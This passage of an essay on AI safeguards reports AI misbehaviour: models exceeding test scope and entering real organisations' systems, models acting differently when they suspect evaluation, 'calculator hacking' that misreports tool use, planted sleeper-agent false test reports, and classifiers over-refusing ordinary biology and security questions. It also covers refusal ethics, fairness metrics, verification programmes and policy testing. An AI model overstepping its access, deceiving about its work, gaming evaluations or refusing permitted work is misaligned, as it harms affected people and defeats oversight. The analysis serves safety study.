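Even a user who wins an appeal may feel that the service treated them as a suspect when they had done nothing wrong. A risk signal can at best measure a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances. People often have such tendencies without acting on them.

### Who might have a complaint

Suppose a student asks how botulinum toxin blocks nerve signals, and a classifier flags the question. The student may object to losing an answer because someone else might misuse it. Biologists may object that the classifier interrupts them far more often than it interrupts accountants, and quickly correcting the student's case would not resolve that complaint. The model might also have a complaint, if it can be wronged.

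The predicted disposition may be the model's rather than the user's. When a service stops an agent because the model seems about to fake a test result, nobody suspects the user. The user is like a passenger whose flight leaves late because the pilot failed a medical check. The airline owes the passenger another pilot and perhaps a refund, but it hasn't judged them. Arguments about punishment and blame therefore concern users only when the service suspects misuse.

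### Punishing someone before the act

The philosopher Christopher New defended punishing people before they offend in "Time and Punishment" (1992). In his example, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells, a motorist called Algy tells an officer, Ben, that he will break the speed limit the next morning. Algy will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket now, but will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes the ticket and cashes Algy's check, and Algy speeds the next morning as promised. New suggested that "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" may stop us from punishing people in advance more often, meaning that we rarely know enough about what they will do.

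New's case rests on retributivism, the view that a wrong calls for a matching harm to the wrongdoer. According to *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012), New saw nothing in that view that requires the harm to come after the wrong.

Saul Smilansky replied in "The Time to Punish" (1994) that Algy can still decide not to speed. Until he speeds, he has a "window of moral opportunity", and punishing him early fails to respect his power to choose. New answered that if we know Algy won't change his mind, giving him time to change it is an empty gesture. Kaiserman, in "What's Wrong with Prepunishment?", sides with New. He imagines that Algy owns a time machine and could go back to prevent an offense he has already committed, but won't. Nobody would say that this unused ability makes it disrespectful to punish him after the offense.

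New's argument applies only when we know beyond reasonable doubt what someone will do, and risk signals fall far short of that. In the report's worked example, about 1.8 percent of flags were right, and even among the 590 highest scores, only about 12 percent were. Waiting to see what those users do would have a point, because most of them would do nothing wrong. New and Smilansky would therefore both have reason to object to punishing users on such scores. Kaiserman sees nothing wrong in principle with punishing in advance, but doubts that the right conditions will ever arise in practice.

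There is also a simpler reason withholding an answer isn't advance punishment. Kaiserman points out that if we lock someone up to prevent a crime and succeed, there is no crime to punish. He also accepts that Ben can't know Algy will speed while Ben is still deciding whether to stop him. A developer is nearly always in Ben's position, because a service that can punish a user for a predicted request can also decline to answer it.

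A refusal can still come with something punitive. Kaiserman notes that punishment normally communicates something to the offender, which mere harm does not. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton received a notice from Claude Code that accused him in this way by calling his request "violative". A neutral notice would have prevented just as much harm. Developers can apply the same test to fees and bans by asking whether they would still impose them if doing so prevented nothing.

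New's argument may also justify more than he claimed. *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* argues that his reasoning would permit punishment before a person has formed a bad intention, because a bad character would be enough to make them blameworthy. That is close to punishing a disposition. Few people would accept this consequence, but a developer who used New's argument to defend banning a user for a pattern of high scores would have to accept it.

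### Restraint without blame

Quarantine is a better comparison for most refusals. Health authorities confine people who may carry a disease without suggesting that they deserve it. Preventive detention is more controversial. It keeps offenders locked up after they have served the punishment they deserve, so that they can't commit more crimes. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) examines six arguments that detention is always worse than quarantine in some respect and rejects them all, but accepts that it may often be worse.

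One of these arguments resembles Smilansky's. Critics say detention treats a person like a dangerous animal instead of someone who can listen to reason. The chapter's reply is that highway median barriers would stop an animal as well as a driver, and they don't seem disrespectful to drivers. A filter that checks every request is much like those barriers. It implies nothing about a particular user until it fires, and even then the developer can tell the user that it may be wrong.

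The chapter takes more seriously the idea that a prediction is unfair if it rests on things the person isn't responsible for, such as age or sex. Past conduct and declared plans are better grounds. A user who writes that they want to poison a neighbor has declared a plan. A toxicologist chose the profession but isn't responsible for poisoners using the same vocabulary.

Quarantine also comes with conditions. The restriction has to be necessary, and the chapter reports that authorities would normally be expected to choose the least harmful and intrusive form and to offer treatment for the condition that makes the person a risk. Some writers add that the authorities should compensate the people they confine. These conditions carry over to flagged requests fairly well:

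| Condition | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Don't withhold an answer that an attacker could easily get elsewhere |
| Least burden | Run a short check before refusing, and withhold only the dangerous part |
| Treatment | Offer a way to clear up the suspicion, such as an appeal |
| Compensation | Don't charge harmless users for the interruption, and restore lost work where possible |

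Anthropic's billing only partly meets the last condition, since a legitimate virologist may have to pay for a request that was blocked to protect other people. Anthropic wants to discourage large-scale attacks, which is a reason to charge attackers, but it could refund researchers who show that their work is legitimate.

How much a harmless person should have to put up with depends on how much it burdens them and how much it helps others. Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues defend quarantine in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* by appealing to a duty of easy rescue, the duty to help others greatly when it takes little sacrifice. With the earlier invented figures, switching a flagged user to a weaker model delays a harmless user by 3 minutes and, at a precision of 1.8 percent, averts an average of 12.6 minutes of harm per flag. That is a small sacrifice for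 a larger benefit, and a ten-second wait is an even smaller sacrifice.

Refusing to answer one question should require less justification than quarantining someone. Douglas reserves the term "infection control" for measures that would ordinarily infringe a person's moral rights. Nobody has a general right to have a chatbot answer a question, although a customer who has paid for the service and built a business on it has a stronger claim.

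### Restricting the account

Suspending a whole account because of past scores is harder to justify than refusing a single request that looks dangerous, because a suspension also blocks the person's harmless work, such as letters and spreadsheets. It is usually less necessary too, since the service could keep checking requests one at a time. It can also easily impose a greater burden than the duty of easy rescue would require anyone to bear, as when a security team loses access for a week.

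Acting on a prediction may also create more evidence for it. Critics of preventive detention argue that a person whom officials label high-risk can become more likely to offend. Something similar can happen to an OpenAI account without any change in the user, because account-wide checks last longer if the user's ordinary work keeps setting off flags. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a smaller version of this problem in Claude Code, where suspicious material earlier in a conversation could cause the service to reject even a simple follow-up message, so security researchers had to restart their sessions.

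An account restriction is easier to defend if a human reviewer has read the conversations and found, for example, that the user kept rewording a blocked request for the same weapon. The user is responsible for that conduct, so the developer can enforce its terms without having to justify acting on a prediction. Extra checks on an account require less evidence, but they should expire automatically.

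### Whether the evidence concerns this person

People are reluctant to hold someone liable based on a statistic, even a good one. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes the case of Mrs. Smith, whom a weaving taxi forces off the road at night. She can't see its color, but six of the town's ten cabs belong to Red Cab, so the probability that a Red Cab driver was responsible is 0.6. A civil court needs only a probability above one half, yet most people feel uneasy about making the company pay. In a second case, two men independently fire at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with 5. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. Convicting the first man of murder seems wrong, although he is 95 percent likely to have fired it.

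Thomson's explanation is that the evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. A witness who saw a red cab would supply one, because the cab's color would explain what the witness saw. Proof that Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening would also supply one, because the party would explain the accident. Thomson calls the party "forward-looking individualized evidence". She argues that a jury relying only on the share of cabs would be right only by luck.

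A probe's score can be individualized in this sense. The activations come before the answer and help produce it, much as the party came before the accident. In the study of tool calls described earlier, shifting the activations changed the model's choice, which supports the causal link. The score comes from the same computation that will produce the reply, whereas a rule that flags everyone who works in a certain country because attacks often come from there uses nothing from the present conversation.

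But the score may be individualized evidence of the wrong thing. Mrs. Smith saw a cab, and Thomson points out that her impression is individualized evidence that a cab caused her accident but not that a red one did, because redness plays no part in making something look like a cab. Suppose the word "botulinum" raises a probe's score. The score is then good evidence that the prompt concerns a toxin, but it is not individualized evidence that the user wants to hurt anyone, since a harmful purpose needn't have affected anything the probe detected. Insofar as probes mainly detect the topic of the prompt, as much of the earlier evidence suggests, their scores are roughly the same kind of evidence about this user's purpose as the number of red cabs is about whether Red Cab caused the accident.

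A request for a dose that wouldn't show up in an autopsy is individualized evidence, because a harmful purpose could well explain the wording. Such evidence can still be weak, and a crime novelist might write the same request. Thomson stresses that the value of individualized evidence doesn't lie in a higher probability, and that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic.

She also holds that the more harm an error would do, compared with the harm of failing to act, the surer a jury must be that its evidence guarantees the conclusion. She was writing about liability, and her argument doesn't rule out using statistics to decide whom to check further. A probe that mostly detects topics can therefore fairly trigger a brief check, but it can't fairly be the only basis for telling someone that they broke the rules.

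Philosophers and lawyers still dispute Thomson's account. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, a reply in the same journal issue, Schmalbeck found her main argument unconvincing, though he was far from sure that she was wrong. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts accept purely statistical evidence in some cases, such as lawsuits over illnesses caused by toxic substances. The uneasiness about Red Cab therefore can't show that the law always requires more than statistics.

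Kaiserman criticizes Roy Sorensen's stricter theory, on which only evidence caused by the crime can justify a guilty verdict. That theory would exclude anything recorded before the act. Kaiserman's counterexample is a witness who heard the killer announce the plan the day before. The killing didn't cause that testimony, but the killer's intention caused both. Thomson's account allows evidence that shares a cause with the crime, so it doesn't rule out a signal just because it comes before the act.

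Other philosophers object that a belief based on bare statistics would be the same if the defendant were innocent. Their idea suggests a test in which a developer collects pairs of prompts on the same subject, one from someone with a legitimate purpose and one from someone without, and checks whether the probe's scores differ. If they don't, the probe can't distinguish the two people, however well it separates both from someone asking for a cooking recipe.

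### Why some professions get more false alarms

Security researchers, biologists and people who build language models have to ask questions that look dangerous. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or an attacker who has copied the code. Google's probe flagged short benign security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary requests. Nobody seems to have published error rates by profession, which would be difficult because a service usually doesn't know its users' jobs.

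There are several ways to measure whether a classifier is fair to people asking about different subjects, and they conflict. Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 questions about software exploits, of which 1,000 would lead to harm, and 100,000 about web design, of which 100 would. In both subjects it catches 90 percent of the harmful requests, and half of its flags are correct. It would still flag 900 harmless questions about exploits and 90 about web design, so a harmless question about exploits would be about ten times as likely to be flagged.

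| | Software exploits | Web design |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.91% | 0.09% |

A flagged request is equally likely to be harmful in both subjects, but a harmless question about exploits is ten times as likely to be flagged as one about web design. The developer could make the false positive rates equal by flagging only about 89 harmless exploit questions. If the classifier still caught 900 of the harmful ones, precision would rise to 91 percent for exploits and stay at 50 percent for web design. To make both precision and false positive rates equal, the classifier would have to catch only about 9 percent of harmful exploit requests instead of 90 percent.

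The general result follows from the formula for precision. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, as before,

f = d × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision

If two groups have the same detection rate d and the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates f must differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this identity to Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017. In the book's example, the two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At the same threshold, precision is fairly similar, at 73.1 and 68.5 percent, but the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent.

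Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reached a related conclusion about calibrated scores. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) summarizes the two results as showing that a calibrated score can't also give both groups the same error rates unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictor is perfect.

The developer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that this depends on how the prediction is used. If a flag leads only to a second look, it may matter most that the system misses the same share of real cases across groups. If it leads to detention, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive means detaining someone who would have done no harm. By that reasoning, a tenfold gap in false positive rates matters little if flagged requests only go through a check that nobody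 notices, but much more if the service refuses them.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness altogether. One reason to be wary of these rates is that they depend on which questions we count in a group. If we also counted 100,000 harmless questions about choosing passwords under "software exploits", and the classifier flagged none of them, the false positive rate would fall from 0.91 to 0.45 percent, even though the same 900 people would still lose their answers.

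If attacks are at least ten times as common among security questions as among ordinary requests, Google's tenfold difference is no worse than equal precision would require. But different base rates can't explain why Fable 5's original safeguards blocked every high-school biology question in one test and none of the philosophy questions. Questions about natural selection in giraffes are hardly more likely to lead to a weapon than questions about philosophy.

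Developers can also reduce the burden without making it equal. If a better classifier raised precision from 50 to 90 percent in both subjects, the ratio between the false positive rates would stay at about ten. But the number of harmless exploit questions flagged would fall from 900 to 100, and a security researcher probably cares most about that number.

### Verified access

The main remedy on offer is to let people prove who they are. OpenAI began expanding its program in April 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October:

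| Level | What it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 people |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people |

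Verification adds evidence that the prompt can't supply. A client's signed permission for a test is much better evidence of the tester's purpose than the vocabulary of the request. Verification can also be quick. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications within two days, and AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described an approval three hours after a block. But Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

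The programs fit established companies best. A self-employed penetration tester can apply only for Defense Access, even with a client's written permission for an attack that falls under the Red Team level. To apply for the Red Team level as a small firm without recognized industry credentials, the tester would need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, and would then need separate approval to work for clients. Students and people on the free plan have even fewer options. AppSec Santa's impression was that early approvals favored people with published work tied to an organization, which leaves out competent people who work privately.

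Some reasons for refusing an applicant have nothing to do with their conduct. An earlier version of Anthropic's program page said the company considers an organization's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force it to share its access. This may be a sensible precaution, but a researcher can't change the laws of the country they work in. OpenAI also weighs how much an applicant could strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which is a good way to distribute a scarce resource but a poor reason to leave a harmless hobbyist with more false alarms than a famous company.

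Researchers in other fields have fewer options. OpenAI's biology route is open only to eligible researchers at approved organizations, which excludes independent scientists. OpenAI's help page lists no similar route for machine-learning researchers. Anthropic restricts some requests about building frontier models, but its cybersecurity program doesn't cover machine-learning research.

Verification also takes away some of users' privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and most participants must let the company retain their data. People who need these programs have usually done nothing suspicious, but the classifier can't distinguish them from attackers. By the standard of least burden, a developer should therefore ask for no more than the decision requires. Permission for one project, backed by a university or a client, would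 often be enough.

A successful verification program for professionals can make things worse for the people it leaves out, such as students and hobbyists. Suppose verified users account for 60,000 of the 99,000 harmless exploit questions in the example, and for none of the harmful ones. The base rate among the remaining 40,000 requests rises from 1 to 2.5 percent. If the developer leaves the threshold alone, unverified users are no worse off. But about 72 percent of the classifier's flags would now be correct, so the developer may lower the threshold until precision falls back to 50 percent. The classifier would then flag at least 900 of the 39,000 harmless unverified requests, or 2.3 percent instead of 0.91 percent.

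### What anyone might owe the model

Joanna Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) is an early and blunt statement of the view that stopping a machine wrongs nobody. She argued that robots are tools that people design and own, and that people shouldn't build robots to which they would owe anything. On this view, a developer who cuts off a model's answer has only the user to consider. Her argument is about what people should build and how they should treat it, and it doesn't prove that a machine could never have experiences that matter.

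Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally. They urged companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies, but did not claim that existing models had moral status. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also treats Claude's moral status as an open question. In 2025, the company let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution with little downside in case the models' welfare matters.

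A model's possible moral status is a stronger objection to some interventions than to others. Every conversation with a model ends, and it is hard to see why stopping one early to prevent harm would be much worse for the model. Steering may be different, because it interferes with the computation while it runs. When Anthropic tested early versions of its hidden safeguard, Mythos 5 showed signs of distress. Nobody knows whether the model felt anything, but if two methods are equally effective, a developer has some reason to avoid the one that produces such signs.

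Smilansky's objection to advance punishment is difficult to apply to a model. The same prompt may lead to deception on one run and honesty on the next, but the difference comes from random sampling, which does not obviously give the model a moral opportunity to choose. Retraining a model because it is disposed to deceive also looks more like repair than punishment. According to New, people may punish corporations for reasons unrelated to human-like agency, which might suggest a similar approach to AI. Philosophical Disquisitions casts doubt on this, because the best accounts of corporate responsibility rely on similarities between corporations and people.

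The third view is that reading a model's internal states raises a question of mental privacy. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to mental privacy in 2017 to protect people from devices that read their brains. "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), by Long, Sebo and Toni Sims, lists surveillance among the AI safety measures that would raise ethical questions if used on humans. It concludes that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong and deserves more study, but it does not develop an argument that probes violate a model's rights.

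Such an argument would have to identify an interest the model has in keeping its activations private. People need mental privacy partly because others could use their thoughts to embarrass or control them. A model may have no comparable interest, and if it tries to hide a plan to deceive its user, a developer has good reason to uncover that plan. A model with moral status might still have a claim against people who read its internals for amusement.

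The user has a much clearer privacy claim over the model's activations than the model does. The model computes them from the user's words, so a developer could train a probe that uses them to estimate whether the user is ill, pregnant or in debt, even if the user never mentioned it. Permission to check activations for signs of a cyberattack doesn't cover estimating these personal details.

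## Testing a response policy

Whether an interruption is fair depends partly on how much harm it prevents. A developer can't measure that from the service's records alone, because when the service refuses a request, nobody sees the answer the model would have written. A policy that stopped 100 attacks could leave the same log as one that interrupted 100 harmless people, with 100 flags, 100 refusals and no harm.

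### What an intervention hides

Courts have the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant beforehand. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants with known outcomes, or labels, aren't a random sample, and an algorithm that looks accurate on them may do badly on everyone else.

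The problem is worse when a new rule is more lenient than the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a company that wanted to automate small-loan decisions. Its records showed whether approved borrowers had repaid, so it could easily check the program's decisions to turn some of them down. But the program would also have approved people the loan officers had rejected, and the company had no repayment records for them.

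A developer that has logged flags without acting on them can test any stricter policy on those logs. Once it starts refusing every request that scores above 0.9, it can't tell from the new records whether a threshold of 0.95 would have been safe, because the model didn't answer requests that scored between 0.9 and 0.95. Retraining the probe on these records could make the probe worse, because they would show no high-scoring requests ending badly.

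Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 70. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and detains the 20 it ranks as riskiest. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining 70 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 70 did. A developer can get the equivalent of a lenient judge's cases by logging a small random share of low-severity flags without responding to them, while responding to the rest.

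### Running the model again

A developer can rerun a model many times from the point where a flag occurred, using the text up to that point, the same version of the model and the same settings. For each run, the developer switches off the response, disconnects any tools from real systems and lets the model continue. A grader then records whether the model misbehaves. Kortukov and colleagues used this method, called resampling, to label their data. It is too slow for live traffic but practical for a sample of past flags.

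If 6 of 200 reruns end badly, the estimated rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 percent by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. With the invented costs used earlier and no further check available, logging was the best response below 0.46 percent, fallback was best from there up to 2.7 percent, and refusal was best above that. The interval rules out logging but includes the 2.7 percent boundary, so the reruns don't settle whether to use fallback or refusal. If 60 of 2,000 reruns ended badly, the interval would shrink to between 2.3 and 3.8 percent and still include the boundary. Close to the boundary, though, the two responses have nearly the same expected cost, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

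Rerunning 200 randomly chosen flags once each is usually better than rerunning one case 200 times. It estimates the system's precision with about the same margin of error as the 200 reruns would give for the single case, and the developer learns about 200 situations instead of one. If none of the 200 ends badly, precision could still be as high as 1.5 percent, so measuring a precision of 1 or 2 percent takes a few thousand reruns.

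Reruns show what the model would have written or done next, but not what the user would have done with it. That is enough to see most of the harm when an agent is about to delete backups, because most of it comes from the deletion itself. But when someone asks about explosives, the developer still has to estimate how many of the people who got an answer would have used it.

The developer has to disconnect the tools, or a rerun could do the damage that the original response prevented. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

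The developer also has to check that the tools are disconnected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

### Simulated tools and suspected tests

A disconnected agent still needs results from its tools, so the developer has to simulate them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this with a language model, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model had to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one, and at first it chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a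 copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The second model's error rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

That is a good result, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves the same way in both settings. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make the agent look better behaved than it is.

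The model may also suspect that it is being tested and change its behavior. In 96 percent of UK AISI's test runs of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses a figure closer to what a tester needs. In 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But the post argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a developer who gets 3 percent from reruns doesn't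 know whether to adjust it up or down.

Misbehavior in a rerun should still count as evidence. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior by a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence.

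More realistic tests arouse less suspicion. UK AISI extended Petri, Anthropic's testing framework, with a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often with this tool than in Petri. Reruns of real conversations have the further advantage that nobody has to invent the situation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as real use or tests. It classified at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The share for reruns was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations. Newer models such as Mythos 5.2 may be better at recognizing tests.

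### Labeled cases, trained models and old traffic

The easiest test uses cases that people have labeled in advance, ideally with the response each case should get rather than just "harmful" or "harmless". Each harmful case needs a realistic benign look-alike, such as a request for an exploit from a security tester who has the client's permission. Otherwise, a probe that detects only the topic could score almost perfectly.

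The set also has to be large. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.05 percent, a developer needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no flags. Even then, the test can't measure precision on real traffic, because the developer chose the mix of cases.

Labeled cases can include only misbehavior that someone has recognized. To estimate how often its cheating monitor missed a case, UK AISI used examples that people had found by hand. It still treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds.

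A developer can also train a model to misbehave, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents. For example, it could train a coding agent to skip tests and claim it ran them whenever a project's name begins with a vowel. The developer then knows which reports are false, so it can run the agent under the full policy and count the false reports that reach the user. It can also run an ordinary model on the same projects. If the alarm goes off just as often, it is responding to the projects rather than the agent's dishonesty.

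A system that misses planted misbehavior in this test has a clear weakness. Passing is less informative, because the training that plants the misbehavior can make it unusually easy to detect. The test also doesn't measure how often an ordinary model misbehaves.

A developer can test the policy on real requests by running stored conversations through the new detector and recording what the policy would have done. This shows how many people the policy would have interrupted and what they were working on. It also lets the developer compare two thresholds fairly, on the same conversations.

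Selective labels limit what a replay can show about harm. Suppose the old policy refused 1,000 stored requests and the new one would answer 400 of them. From the records alone, the number of bad outcomes among those 400 could be anything from 0 to 400. D'Amour describes bounds of this kind, which widen as the new system allows more cases that the old one blocked. Reruns can narrow the bounds. If the developer reruns each of the 400 requests once and 4 end badly, the share of such requests that end badly is probably between 0.4 and 2.5 percent.

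Replaying stored conversations also can't show how users would have reacted to a different answer. The user's second message replied to the old model's first answer, so once the new policy changes that answer, the rest of the stored conversation no longer fits.

### Forecasting base rates from simulated deployment

In a study published in July 2026, Williams and colleagues used a form of replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its release. They took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after automatically removing identifying details. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 graded the replies for each kind of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts.

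The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the main results provide little evidence about agents.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. They settled the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

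| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Overall, the simulation did no better than this. It was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. For changes of that size, it predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time across the releases. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently, because that is when relying on the old rate would mislead a developer most.

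The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the software they used for reruns and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

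A developer can use such a forecast as the base rate in the precision formula. Suppose a simulation finds 20 cases of some kind of misuse per 100,000 requests. The probe from the worked example, which catches 90 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest, would have a precision of about 26 percent. Precision would be about 7 percent if the real rate were a fifth of the forecast, and about 64 percent if it were five times the forecast. With the invented costs, refusing without a further check made sense only when precision was above about 17 percent. The forecast would therefore justify immediate refusal, but if the real rate were at the low end of this range, the system should check first. A developer who has only a forecast would be wise to include the check until they have confirmed the rate on real traffic.

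The simulation should run with the new safeguards switched off. People setting a policy need to know how often the model would misbehave if nobody intervened, and a rate measured with the safeguards on would leave out the cases they prevent.

Simulated deployment reveals little about very rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10 percent chance of including even one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. This still wouldn't reveal harms that become possible only when a new model gets a new tool, because the old conversations don't involve that tool.

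### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the new system scores live traffic and records what it would have done, but users get the same service as before. Anthropic tested its probe cascade this way, and the 0.05 percent refusal rate comes from that test.

Two systems that refuse equally often on public data can refuse at different rates on live traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set the thresholds of two of its earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused almost twice as large a share as the other.

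A shadow deployment also largely avoids selective labels. The model answers flagged requests as usual, so the developer can see which answers were harmful, except where an existing safeguard intervened. The developer should leave those safeguards running and decide in advance which shadow flags are serious enough that someone must act on them.

Because nobody receives the new response, the test can't show whether users would give up, complain or rephrase, or whether attackers would adapt. It can also be slow. On the hypothetical service with 100 bad cases among 10 million daily requests, a shadow deployment on 1 percent of traffic would include about one bad case a day.

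### Randomized trials of responses

A developer can only learn how people react to a response by trying it on some of them. A small trial can randomly assign low-severity flags to different responses. For suspected fake product reviews, for example, the service might log a third of the cases without intervening, ask users about their purpose in another third, and refuse the rest. Later differences between the groups in harm, abandoned work or complaints are due to the responses or to chance.

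Such a trial also gets around part of the selective labels problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed their method for bail decisions. If researchers randomly assign each case to one of two live systems, they can tell which system classifies people better, even though they never learn what the detained people would have done. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would offend if released. If fewer offenses occur in one group, its system must have detained more of those people. Researchers can then weigh this against how many people each system detained.

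Comparing groups that get different responses assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The service should therefore assign a response to each account, or to each organization where colleagues share work, rather than to each request. Otherwise, someone who got a refusal could ask again and get an answer. A response that produces many appeals can also affect the other groups by taking up reviewers' time.

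Trials work best for common, mild outcomes. If a gentler response reduced the share of users who abandon a task from 10 to 8 percent, a trial with about 3,200 accounts in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If a response halved the rate of a harm that affects one account in 100,000, a trial would need nearly 5 million accounts in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

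Some harms are too grave to risk in a trial that gives one group less protection. They include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on hospitals or power grids, sexual exploitation of children, encouragement of suicide, and irreversible actions by an agent with access to important systems. A developer can still compare two versions of the policy that offer the same protection, such as a refusal with a short explanation and one with a longer explanation. To compare versions that differ in protection, it has to rely on simulations and attacks by testers.

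A trial also shouldn't secretly give users worse answers, for the same reasons a permanent policy shouldn't. The developer should tell users that it runs trials and decide beforehand what results would end one early. No developer appears to have published a randomized trial of responses to risk signals, so the case for using a fallback rather than refusing, or for asking a question rather than doing either, still rests mostly on estimates of each response's drawbacks.

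### Review after launch

After launch, the developer can compare its forecasts with actual rates, rerun a sample of flagged conversations and have people read a sample of unflagged ones. It should choose both samples at random rather than from complaints and news stories, which come disproportionately from people who know how to attract attention.

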